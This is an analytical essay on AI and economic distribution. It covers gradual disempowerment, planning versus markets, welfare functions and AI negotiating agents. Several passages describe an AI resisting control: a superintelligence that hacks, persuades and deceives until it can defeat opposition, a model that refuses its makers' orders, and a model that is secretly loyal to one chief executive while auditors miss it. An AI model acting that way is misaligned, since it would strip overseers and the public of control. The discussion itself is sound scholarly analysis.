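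In this outcome, no single party allocates goods. AI systems approve loans, set prices and draft budgets, each faithfully following the instructions of some firm or ministry, and their combined decisions determine who gets what. Aligning every individual system would not help. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

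Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that, in the theory, feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious resistance. He expects people to organise, fight over AI and change its course, perhaps violently. They may do so well before the technology arrives, because the prospect alone will alarm them.

Some historical evidence supports him. Carvalho notes that industrialisation brought political upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution, and that advanced economies built welfare states to prevent it. But workers could threaten revolution because factories and armies could not run without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that power. The objection is therefore much stronger for the next few years than for a fully automated economy. Resistance in one country also won't be enough if others carry on.

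*How to Count AIs* (2026) offers a legal reply, proposing to give AI agents a corporate form so that the law can hold them liable. It argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax what AI firms accumulate. This is true on paper, but Kulveit and colleagues predict that elections will affect less and less, not that they will be abolished. The vote will keep its force if the machines that carry out laws reliably obey the legislature, so the reply depends on keeping those machines corrigible.

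#### A model of human leverage

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models leverage as a bargain in which people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People had the whole unit before, but AI makes the resources they keep *s* times as productive, so they need a share of only 1/*s* to be as well off as before. If *s* is 5, they need 20%.

The AI in the basic model does not care about people at all, so it gives them resources only in return for something. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. An agreement can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

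θ < 1 − 1/*s*,

provided that people need no more than that same share to keep working. With *s* at 5, *θ* has to be below 0.8. An AI that would produce 70% of its full output alone gains by leaving people a quarter of the resources, since it then produces 75%. An AI that would produce 90% alone loses by leaving them even 20%. How capable it is makes no difference, because capability multiplies both sides of the comparison equally.

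People could also bargain by threatening damage. If the AI needs no human help (*θ* = 1), people keep their old standard of living only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output. Mohseni expects this leverage to weaken as output grows, because a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of the total. Without either kind of leverage, people depend entirely on the AI's alignment.

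The formula also gives some reason for optimism. If *s* rises to 100, people need only 1% of the resources, so an AI that would lose just 2% of its output without them still has reason to make a deal, as long as people can keep working on that share. Growth reduces the share of resources people need, while automation makes their help less valuable, and the model doesn't establish which will happen faster. Mohseni acknowledges that growing AI independence is an assumption, not a result. He also cites Barnett for the contrary view that an AI with no need of people has less reason to harm them.

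### Would superintelligence end liberal democracy?

A bolder argument, which appeared in 2026, holds that superintelligence would by default end liberal democracy even if it were perfectly aligned. Liberal democracy here means the rule of law, limits on government and votes for citizens. The argument has four premises:

1. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage.
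2. Whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition.
3. By default, one holder will control the first superintelligence before anyone can balance it.
4. If one holder can defeat all opposition, democracy survives only as long as that holder allows it.

The country in which superintelligence first appears would then hardly matter, because the result would be a global dictatorship in fact if not in name. For example, the head of a military research project might keep the machine for himself. If the president sent the army to seize the data centre, the machine would defeat it, and the project head would ignore any law Congress passed ordering him to hand over control.

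Most of this depends on premise 2. A new superintelligence would be software in a building that needs electricity, cooling and spare parts. If the army cut the power, the machine couldn't restore it by intelligence alone. It would need robots and weapons, a copy of itself somewhere else, or enough time to work in secret. Defenders of the premise reply that a superintelligence would foresee all this and would hack, persuade and deceive until it was ready. That may be right if its advantage over humans is big enough, but nobody can measure the advantage of a system that doesn't exist. The premise looks much stronger in a country that has already automated its army and factories.

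Premise 3 also depends on how far ahead the first developer to reach superintelligence is. If several developers reach it within weeks of each other, each can oppose the others. Hanson and Tegmark disagree about how large the lead would be.

Opponents who couldn't win could also make victory so damaging that the holder would prefer to bargain. Nuclear deterrence works this way, and damage plays the same role in Mohseni's model. A nuclear-armed state facing subjection could make a very serious threat, unless the machine had found a way to disable the state's missiles.

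The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and neither its generals nor its scientists used it to overthrow their own government. Anyone who tried would still have needed many other people, because a bomb can't patrol a street or collect a tax, and it took thousands of people to build and deliver. A machine that could do those people's jobs would remove this restraint.

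Premise 2 is therefore plausible if the holder has a long lead and society is highly automated, but doubtful if neither is true, so the conclusion is a serious warning about timing. It doesn't show that democracy is doomed whatever people do, and it isn't meant to, since the argument allows for two ways out.

In one scenario, AI progresses slowly and control of it is widely shared at every stage, so that no new generation of systems can overpower all the copies of the previous one. This is hard to arrange because leading systems need very expensive computers. Spreading the systems widely also puts them within reach of terrorists and criminals.

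Under the other, the superintelligence protects democracy and refuses any order to violate people's liberties, including orders from its makers. It would then not be corrigible on that point, even if it had misunderstood democracy. People might also want a better form of government one day and find that the machine would not let them adopt it. (Some philosophers think people should hand power to a sufficiently good machine on purpose, which is a question about legitimacy.)

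### Power stays spread over many holders

For power to stay spread out, people and institutions need AI systems that obey them and are good enough to compete, and each must keep something that others need and can't take. They also have to stop anyone who pulls ahead from removing the checks on power. Goods would then reach people as they do now, through markets, taxes, courts and parliaments. No one could decide the distribution alone, though society could still be very unequal.

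*Building Political Superintelligence* argues that AI could make a society more democratic than any so far. The printing press made information easier to get, and AI makes it easier to analyse and act on. There is good evidence that information matters to democracy. Snyder and Strömberg found that where American newspapers covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less along party lines, and legislators worked harder. A personal AI delegate could do much more than a newspaper. It could read the documents for every school board meeting, warn a parent that a bus route is about to close, draft her objection and tell her later how each member voted. It might also claim a benefit she didn't know about.

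Early experiments with such delegates have gone rather badly. AI models in Japan recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read the party's website but very little from newspapers. Agents that did repetitive, grinding work began to express more Marxist views, which would be a problem in a delegate meant to keep its owner's opinions. Small changes in the wording of shareholder proposals reversed an AI's advice on how to vote. A group of agents told to govern themselves did almost nothing except expand their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000.

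Researchers can probably fix many of these faults, but ownership of the delegates is a harder problem. *Building Political Superintelligence* asks what would happen if a citizen told her agent to file a complaint against the company whose model it runs on. The company can alter the model at any time, and she has no way to check whether the agent is working for her.

Better information also helps citizens only if those in power have some reason to listen. A ruler with an automated army could ignore even a very well-informed public. AI delegates could still be most useful before anyone has such an army, when voters can still pass laws on who may control AI. The hopeful and gloomy arguments are largely about different periods, and the tools would have to be available in the earlier one.

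### Who holds power over frontier AI now

Companies control frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published principles for their models or their AI work. *Building Political Superintelligence* points out that each company writes, interprets and enforces its own principles, and can rewrite them at any time. It suggests that companies could accept outside reviewers with the power to halt a model, if their competitors do the same.

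In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private firms keep developing AGI but let investors anywhere in the world buy shares, while the host government sets safety rules and protects foreign shareholders. He argues that this would include more of the world than a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and would be easier to set up than an international laboratory like CERN, since stock markets and company law already exist. The plan would spread income from AI more widely than control, because founders often keep most of the votes and a host government could seize the machines in a crisis. People without savings couldn't buy shares, though their governments could hold stakes for them.

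Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, and its government has chosen to work with them. For part of 2026 it did so out of public view. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about its unpublished rules for frontier models. In September, a coalition of groups asked for the rules to be released, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews AI models.

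On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they are aligned, including checks that they don't hack other systems
- an internal team to make sure the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
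- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

The accord is voluntary. It creates no common auditor and sets no single method of testing, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*. But The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Vice President JD Vance made clear the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. An executive order directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days.

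These controls address some of the five outcomes much better than others. Monitoring for unintended hacking is a sensible precaution against a machine taking power. But the stated aim is technology that "behaves as intended", and the company decides what that means. A model that secretly obeyed the company's chief executive would be behaving as he intended. An outside auditor might discover the loyalty, but the company chooses the auditor, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a model. It also doesn't address the slow transfer of work and decisions that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

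Trump followed it on 4 October with a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) describes the force's task as coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in superintelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits the early part of Carvalho's story, in which AI companies and the security state grow together, though coordinating federal efforts is much less than merging the two.

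Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and agreed on dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, mentions no penalty for a company that misses a date.

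## How a machine planner would work out what to produce

Whoever controlled a superintelligent machine, people or machines would still have to decide how much bread, steel and electricity to produce. In a market economy, these amounts result from millions of smaller decisions by firms and households, which prices roughly coordinate. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central planner could do as well, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate.

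People debating machine planning mix up three problems. A planner has to compute a plan in which the quantities add up, so that bakeries get enough flour and mills get enough grain. It also has to learn what people want and what producers can do, and it has to discover goods and methods that nobody has tried. A machine might be very good at one of these and poor at another. For example, it could calculate exactly how much flour 5,000 loaves require when people want only 4,000, or it could supply the right number of loaves for fifty years without discovering that they could be sold sliced.

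### From Mises to Kantorovich

The debate began in Vienna after the First World War. According to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Otto Neurath argued that the war had shown governments could plan a complex economy, and that money would become unnecessary. His colleague Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that such a planner could not compare costs. If the state owned all the factories, land and machines, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no market prices. A planner choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one would know how many tonnes of each material it needed, but not which bridge would require society to give up more.

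In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange accepted that planners need prices but thought a planning board could set them. The board would announce a price for steel, raise it if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up, much as a market does. Decades later he decided that a computer could replace this trial and error by solving equations. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes him calling the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and predicting that a computer would solve the equations in under half a second.

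Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the difficulty in planning is getting the data, not solving the equations. Economists had already worked out what conditions the best plan must satisfy if someone has all the data. But nobody does, because much of it is what Hayek calls knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a farmer's knowledge of which corner of a field floods. Such knowledge may be out of date by next week. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without acquiring it. If someone finds a valuable new use for tin, its price rises, and other users economise on tin without having to find out why.

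The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich treated planning as a problem of getting the most output from limited resources. His method also produces a number for each scarce resource, showing how much more the plan would achieve with one more unit. If another hour on a lathe would yield three more pumps, the hour is worth three pumps. These numbers serve as accounting prices, as Fernández Salguero (2026) explains in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, and calculating them requires no market. They are a good answer to Mises but not to Hayek, because the planner must already know what resources exist and what they can produce.

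### Computing a plan

In 1993 Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* that modern computers could plan an economy in detail, in tonnes and hours instead of money. They relied on the input-output method developed by the economist Wassily Leontief, which starts from a recipe for each product. An economy with two goods, fuel and machinery, might have these recipes:

| | Making one unit of fuel | Making one unit of machinery |
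|---|---|---|
| Fuel used up | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Machinery used up | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose households want 40 units of each good. Producing only 40 would leave them short, because industry uses up some of both. The planner therefore has to find a total output *x* that covers what industry uses and what households want:

*x* = *Ax* + *d*

Here *A* is the table of recipes, *d* is household demand, and *Ax* is what industry uses up in producing *x*. The planner can find *x* by working backwards in rounds. Making 40 units of each good uses up 20 of each (for fuel, 0.2 × 40 + 0.3 × 40). Making those 20 uses up another 10, making those 10 uses up another 5, and so on. The sum 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + … approaches 80, so the economy has to produce 80 units of each good to deliver 40 to households.

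Cockshott and Cottrell also wanted to count the labour in each product. If a unit of fuel takes one hour of direct work and a unit of machinery takes three, delivering a unit to a household takes 3.5 hours for fuel and 4.5 for machinery, including the work in all the inputs. The planner can then compare products by the labour they require, without a market. But this count treats every hour of work as alike and leaves out scarce land and minerals. In an automated economy, the planner would have to count something else, such as energy.

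Real economies are much bigger, but computers handle them well. Fernández Salguero ran ninety such rounds for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, found that ordinary hardware could easily plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final ones. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, worked with roughly twelve million items a year, according to Ova (2026) in *Crisis without Collapse*. Ova thinks a realistic plan would involve at least ten billion quantities, since it would have to count bread in Lyon on Tuesday separately from bread in Lille on Friday. With the best method known, a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about six days to solve a problem of that size.

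That estimate assumes that inputs and outputs scale smoothly, but often they don't. Half a bridge is useless, and the first car off an assembly line costs far more than the ten-thousandth. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the exact best plan under such conditions, and a superintelligence might not find one either. But markets don't find the best plan either, as Ova admits, so a machine that came reasonably close would be good enough to compete, which makes computation the weakest of the old objections to planning.

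Chile's Project Cybersyn, often cited as an early attempt at computer planning, was a more modest system for monitoring industry under Salvador Allende's government. Factories reported their production by telex in almost real time, statistical software flagged unusual figures, and people decided what to do about them. Samothrakis considers it the closest anyone has come to automated planning, although it was only partly working when Augusto Pinochet's coup ended it in 1973. The Soviet Union got less far, because the authorities balked at the cost of the nationwide computer network that Victor Glushkov proposed in 1962. Cybersyn is evidence that a government can collect industrial data quickly and spot problems, but it doesn't show whether a computer could have run Chile's economy.

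### When the figures are wrong

Suppose households still want 40 units of fuel, but regional offices ask for 55 because they expect the planner to cut every request. The same equations now give an output of 102.5 units of fuel and 90 of machinery, an increase of 22.5 and 10 units. Of the extra fuel, 15 units end up in storage tanks. Industry uses up the other 7.5 units, and all the extra machinery, to produce those 15. The false request adds 52.5 hours of work, about a sixth of what the plan based on accurate requests required.

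False figures do more harm when capacity is short. If the machinery works can't make more than 80 units and the planner puts fuel first, the fuel plants take so much machinery that households get 32.5 units instead of 40. The computer solves the problem just as quickly with false figures, and the arithmetic doesn't reveal the error.

Samothrakis proposes a system that would depend heavily on honest reports. Every day, citizens would tell the planner what they want and factories would report their recipes, and the planner would recalculate overnight. He assumes that everyone involved has an interest in cooperating. He concedes that Hayek's objection is "still very valid" for goods on which tastes differ widely. But he argues that forecasts based on past consumption should work for food, shelter, electricity and health care, because most people want similar things and their habits change slowly.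 This seems right for these basics, and his plan would supply only them and leave the rest to the market.

### The 2026 benchmark

Fernández Salguero tested planning against markets in a simulated economy with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner used demand data that contained some error and solved the input-output equations. In the ordinary market, firms adjusted output and prices over ten rounds. A stronger version of the market, the "meta-market", had smoother prices and more protection against shortages. A separate part of the program scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and violations of rights, with lower scores being better.

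| | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss in ten training worlds | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| Mean loss in five further worlds | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
| Unmet demand for essentials in a fuel crisis | 0.0767 | 0.7806 | 0.6721 |

The planner won in every world and under all 25 ways of weighting the losses. Fernández Salguero also used a program to search for disruptions that would make the planner lose to the meta-market. It found none, but it tried only eighteen steps for each kind of world.

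He nevertheless denies that the results show planning to be superior, and his reasons are convincing. In a typical world, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, because the program scattered 140 firms at random and no firm could move into an empty sector. The planner set a target for all 150. Firms also didn't have to buy the inputs in the recipe table, so the two systems were not using the same technology. The planner gave priority to essential goods, which the scoring rewarded, while the markets had no reserves or rationing. And the program fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero, so no plan could score badly for them.

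The comparison is even less reliable because the scoring measures total output against what households want, without subtracting what industry uses. In the fuel and machinery example, it would count all 80 units of fuel as available to households, although only 40 reach them.

The evidence that the equations are manageable is still fairly strong. A rule protecting essential supplies can also matter a lot in a crisis, though a market with strategic reserves might do just as well. Fernández Salguero wants a new version in which firms can enter empty sectors and both systems face the same shortages.

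### What producers know

Hayek's farmer has an advantage over the planner only as long as the planner can't obtain what the farmer knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is making such knowledge portable. A shopkeeper used to know better than any executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Walmart's headquarters can now work that out from its till data.

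Their model compares central and local ownership of a business with *N* local units. Headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them. Coordination makes a manager's effort *λ* times as valuable, and a manager working without headquarters would achieve a fraction *α* of what the two achieve together. If local knowledge can travel and the units are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

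*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

If the headquarters of a 100-shop chain can follow only ten shops, and *α* is 0.2, coordination must make effort about 12 times as valuable for the formula to guarantee that centralising is better. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, 1.2 times is enough. But if managers can't pass on what they know, local ownership does better in the model.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. A franchise's headquarters has expertise in marketing and supply chains, but a restaurant owner with a good enough AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a franchise. He also doubts that a model of firms can settle anything about command economies. Walmart plans internally, but it is guided by prices it doesn't fully control and by the risk of bankruptcy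 if it plans badly, and a national planner would have neither.

Under machine rule, though, most producers might be the planner's own robots. A robot tractor could report the flooded corner directly and would have no reason to exaggerate its need for diesel, unless it had goals of its own. The planner's information about what producers can do could then be at least as good as a market's.

### What people want

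Households are a harder case. Ova argues that more intelligence would help with computation but would not reveal people's preferences. If requests are free, everyone gains by asking for too much. The planner starts to discount the requests, people ask for still more, and eventually the requests contain no information. Making people give something up for what they request would stop this, but that would amount to charging prices.

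People may also not know what they want until they have to choose. A family may say in a survey that it wants a bigger kitchen, but that doesn't show whether it would give up its summer holiday to pay for one. An AI planner would have learned people's preferences from records of such choices. If it abolished prices, the records would stop, and the planner would have to rely on ageing data and its own guesses. Ova calls this "an argument, not a theorem" and says it would be refuted if someone found a way to learn what people want without making them choose within a budget.

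The argument supports prices more than it supports private ownership. A machine that owned every factory could still give each person the same number of credits, raise the price of whatever ran short and learn from what people bought. This is close to Lange's proposal and to the Australian society in Brain's "Manna". Ova accepts that such a system would keep the price mechanism. He also cites a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, but it limits markets as much as planners. According to the theorem, no rule for trade between one buyer and one seller with private valuations can be voluntary, self-financing and fully efficient while also giving both sides reason to report their valuations honestly.

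A superintelligence might do without prices by getting to know each person extremely well. Suppose it has watched Leila for ten years and can predict better than she can which flat she would choose. She gains nothing by exaggerating her needs, because it ignores what she says. In a test of this kind in Fernández Salguero's simulation, an auditor compared people's requests with a signal of their true needs. Those who exaggerated did worse on average, and the auditor caught 91% of them. But the program gave the auditor an accurate signal from the start, whereas a real planner would have to obtain one.

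*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), a strongly pro-market work that follows Mises and Hayek, claims to prove that no general procedure can decide whether an economy is able to reach a given goal. Yet it expressly does not rule out an omniscient planner with full insight into everyone's valuations. A superintelligence would not be omniscient, but it might know enough about Leila to house her well.

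Even without money, the planner would still have some evidence of what people want. Leila still has only 24 hours in a day, so if she spends her evenings at the piano instead of in the garden, the planner learns something about how much she values each. It learns much less about choices that take no time, such as whether she would accept a smaller flat in return for a sea view.

The planner would also have trouble checking its predictions. If it gives Leila the smaller flat and she seems content, it may have predicted correctly, or she may have got used to the place. It could find out by letting her swap flats with other people, but once many people are swapping, flats by the sea acquire a price. So even a planner with a very good model of people's wishes has a reason to let them make some choices within a budget, at least as a test. Relying on prediction alone would also require constantly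 observing people's private lives, which could help a ruler stay in power.

People's own knowledge might also shrink. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models an economy in which AI gives people personal advice. If the advice becomes accurate enough and people make much less effort to learn as a result, the general knowledge they share can eventually disappear, even though the advice stays good. A planner that gave such advice would then be destroying knowledge it relied on to plan, if it depended on what people had learned for themselves.

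### Finding new goods

Data about existing goods may be of little help in predicting demand for goods that don't exist yet. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway. Cosmos Institute argues that Sony could not have arrived at the Walkman by asking more customers, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

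The story is weaker evidence against planning than it first appears. Morita led his company and overruled almost everyone below him, roughly as a central planner would. His judgement succeeded where surveys had failed, and a superintelligence might have better judgement than he did. The market contributed by letting customers refuse the product. A planner could do the same by making a few thousand players, offering them for credits and stopping production if nobody wanted one.

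Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that removing the market removes entrepreneurs, whom neither AI nor careful planning can recreate. This is plausible for present AI but hard to reconcile with superintelligence, which would presumably be better than people at business too. A better reason for concern is that a single planner has to approve every experiment. In a market, an inventor whom nine investors turn away can try a tenth, but a single planner's mistaken refusal is final unless the planner lets others use resources for projects it expects to fail.

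### A moving target

AI may also make the economy harder to plan, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise, because machines can create new contingencies as fast as other machines learn to handle them. If every firm had an AI that redesigned its products weekly, switched suppliers hourly and tried to anticipate the planner's next decision, a planner far more capable than Gosplan would also face a far more complicated economy.

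Ova estimates that, with the method he considers, computing ten times as many quantities takes about 230 times as long. If a plan took six days to compute, one with ten times as many quantities would take nearly four years on the same computer. Faster computers would make up some of the difference, but not necessarily all.

How hard it would be to plan production depends on who else has advanced AI. If many systems competed, the planner would have to predict the behaviour of systems nearly as capable as itself. A single superintelligence that had suppressed its rivals, like Tegmark's benevolent dictator, would have to predict only people and its own machines. It could simplify the economy further by offering fewer kinds of goods. Planning would therefore be easiest where people had the least power to object to the plan.

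### Agents that bargain for people

AI could instead make decentralised decisions work better. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people with clear property rights can reach an efficient arrangement without a government if bargaining takes little time and money. Bargaining usually takes a lot of both, but *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a hope among economists that AI agents will bring about a "Coasean Singularity", in which agreements take far less time and money to make.

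Suppose a bakery's delivery van wakes thirty neighbours every night, and they have a right to quiet. A silent van would cost the bakery €40 a night. Nobody today would negotiate with thirty people over that, but AI agents acting for the bakery and the neighbours could do it in seconds. If the noise does each neighbour €1 of harm a night, the best arrangement is for the bakery to keep its van and pay them €30 a night in total, and the agents could reach it without a planner knowing anything about the street.

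However, each agent works for its owner and has a reason to exaggerate the noise. If all thirty claim €2 each, the bakery expects to pay €60, so it buys the silent van for €40 to prevent a nuisance worth only €30. False reports can therefore waste resources in a bargain as well as in a plan, even when agents make bargaining easy.

Early experiments give some reason for caution. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews research in which AI shopping agents showed systematic biases and their choices varied with the underlying model. Other research found that agents negotiating without a mediator could reach very uneven results. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which simulated a market of AI customers and businesses, concludes that the benefits depend on designing the market to help agents search and communicate, and to withstand their bad decisions. Better agents may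 choose more sensibly, but they would presumably also be better at exploiting weaker ones.

Even excellent negotiators could not prevent some harms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps what it saves on wages, but the workers it dismisses also buy less from other firms. A worker's agent can bargain only with her employer, while other firms bear most of the lost sales. The firms could agree to automate less, but nearly all of them would have to join, and each would do better by staying out. Agents can also collude. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) proposes that AI agents negotiate a licence for each use of an author's work, and lists collusion, conflict and failure to coordinate as ways such a market could break down.

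A more ambitious proposal, by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, would have AI intermediaries represent large groups of consumers and pay suppliers for the benefit they deliver. A gym, for example, would earn money when its members got fitter rather than when they forgot to cancel their memberships. Cosmos Institute objects that the intermediary would have to decide what counts as a benefit, using criteria that most people would never inspect. The intermediary would then be doing much of a planner's work, though people could still switch to a competitor.

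Agent markets would also need some central calculation. Existing technical standards let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* finds that none yet settles who gets a resource that many agents want. An auction could settle this, and *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out that although the information in an auction is spread among the bidders, a single auctioneer works out who has won. A machine could run millions of such auctions a day without deciding what anyone ought to want. The winners would still depend on how much money each bidder started with, so even perfect auctions would not settle which distribution of goods to aim for.

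## How a machine would decide who gets what

With or without auctions, a planner has to decide how much each person should get. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) sets out what the planner must decide first: what to give, what the programme should achieve, what information to use in choosing recipients, and how many people it can help. More data and computing power improve the information and may let the same budget help more people, but they don't determine what the programme should achieve.

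### Three ways to score a distribution

A social welfare function ranks distributions by combining the welfare of all individuals into one score. Suppose three people have incomes *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, and let income stand for welfare for the moment. Three simple functions are:

- the sum of incomes: *W* = *y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃
- the product of incomes: *W* = *y*₁ × *y*₂ × *y*₃
- the smallest income: *W* = min(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃)

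Multiplying incomes gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, because log(*y*₁ × *y*₂ × *y*₃) = log *y*₁ + log *y*₂ + log *y*₃. On this scale, doubling anyone's income counts the same, so raising a poor person's income from 10 to 20 is worth as much as raising a rich person's from 90 to 180.

Now suppose an economy can produce any of these results:

| | Incomes | Sum | Product | Smallest |
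|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 30, 10 | **130** | 27,000 | 10 |
| B | 60, 35, 25 | 120 | **52,500** | 25 |
| C | 34, 33, 33 | 100 | 37,026 | **33** |

Option A has the highest sum of incomes, B the highest product and C the highest minimum. A superintelligence would calculate the same figures as anyone else, so greater intelligence alone does not settle the choice. It might find a fourth option, such as (95, 50, 40), that beats the others on all three scores, and that would be extremely valuable. But once it had found every such improvement, one person could gain only if another lost, and the three functions would again rank different options highest.

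Economists often put all three functions on one scale:

*W* = Σ (*y*^(1 − *η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*)

Here Σ means adding over everyone, and a higher *η* gives more weight to people with low incomes. Setting *η* to 0 ranks distributions by the sum of incomes, values close to 1 rank them by the sum of their logarithms, and very large values rank them by the smallest income. In the example, A scores highest up to an *η* of about 0.3, B from there to about 3, and C above that. The choice of *η* depends partly on how quickly extra money loses its value to someone who already has plenty, which a machine could study. It also depends on a moral judgement about how much more a worse-off person's welfare should count, and it's hard to see what measurement could settle that.

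Each function also has awkward results. Maximizing the sum would mean taking the poorest person's last ten coins if that gave the richest person eleven. The product is zero whenever anybody has nothing, so it is the same for a country with one destitute person as for a country with a million. Ranking by the smallest income puts C above (90, 80, 32), although two people would be far better off under (90, 80, 32) and the third only slightly worse off.

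These disagreements might seem less important in an automated economy. If output no longer depended on human effort, a planner could divide a fixed total equally without discouraging anyone from working. The product and the smallest income would both favour that, and the sum would be indifferent. But people have different needs. Suppose Mara has a disability and needs two coins to live as well as Omar does on one, and the planner has 90 coins for the two of them. If it scores living standards instead of coins, the sum gives all 90 to Omar, because each coin does more for him. The product gives them 45 each. The smallest score is highest when Mara gets 60 and Omar 30, which leaves them equally well off. (Counting digital minds among the recipients could change the result again.)

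### Asking people what they want

The most obvious way to choose a goal is to let people vote. If the three people in the example consider only their own incomes, the first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, B, A. B beats each of the others by two votes to one. But if the third person still likes C best and comes to prefer A to B, perhaps because he expects the richest person to pay for medical research, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner.

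The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet four modest conditions. The method must accept whatever rankings people have, put X above Y if everyone does, compare X and Y using only people's rankings of those two, and give nobody the power to dictate the result. The theorem covers every such method, including any that a superintelligence might devise.

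However, the theorem applies only to rankings. A planner that also knows how much each person gains or loses, and can compare gains between people, can use a social welfare function such as the sum of logarithms. But someone must then decide when two people's gains are equal, and people may exaggerate their own, as they might with any planner.

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) doubt that there is a collective will to discover. They look at tools such as Polis, which lets people write statements and vote on each other's, then picks out statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Language models can also draft a summary of what thousands of people have written. Each tool uses its own definition of a representative opinion, and a different definition would give a different answer. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore use the results to help people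 understand each other, not to make binding decisions. People accept election results even though these also depend on the rules, but voters know those rules and can campaign to change them, which is harder to do with the inner workings of a language model.

#### An AI that campaigned for votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested whether an AI could design a way of sharing money that people would vote for. In their online game, four players received coins each round and chose how many to put into a common fund, which then grew by 60%. One player always received ten coins, and the other three received between two and ten each. The researchers compared the AI's rule for sharing the fund with three standard rules.

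If the richest player puts in five of their ten coins and the others each put in both of theirs, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

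The researchers trained neural networks to imitate real players and their votes, then trained the AI to design a rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. They tested the rule on new people who played for real money. It won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. It also won 63.3% against human referees who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the AI's rule took account of how much a player could afford to give, but players who gave less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back.

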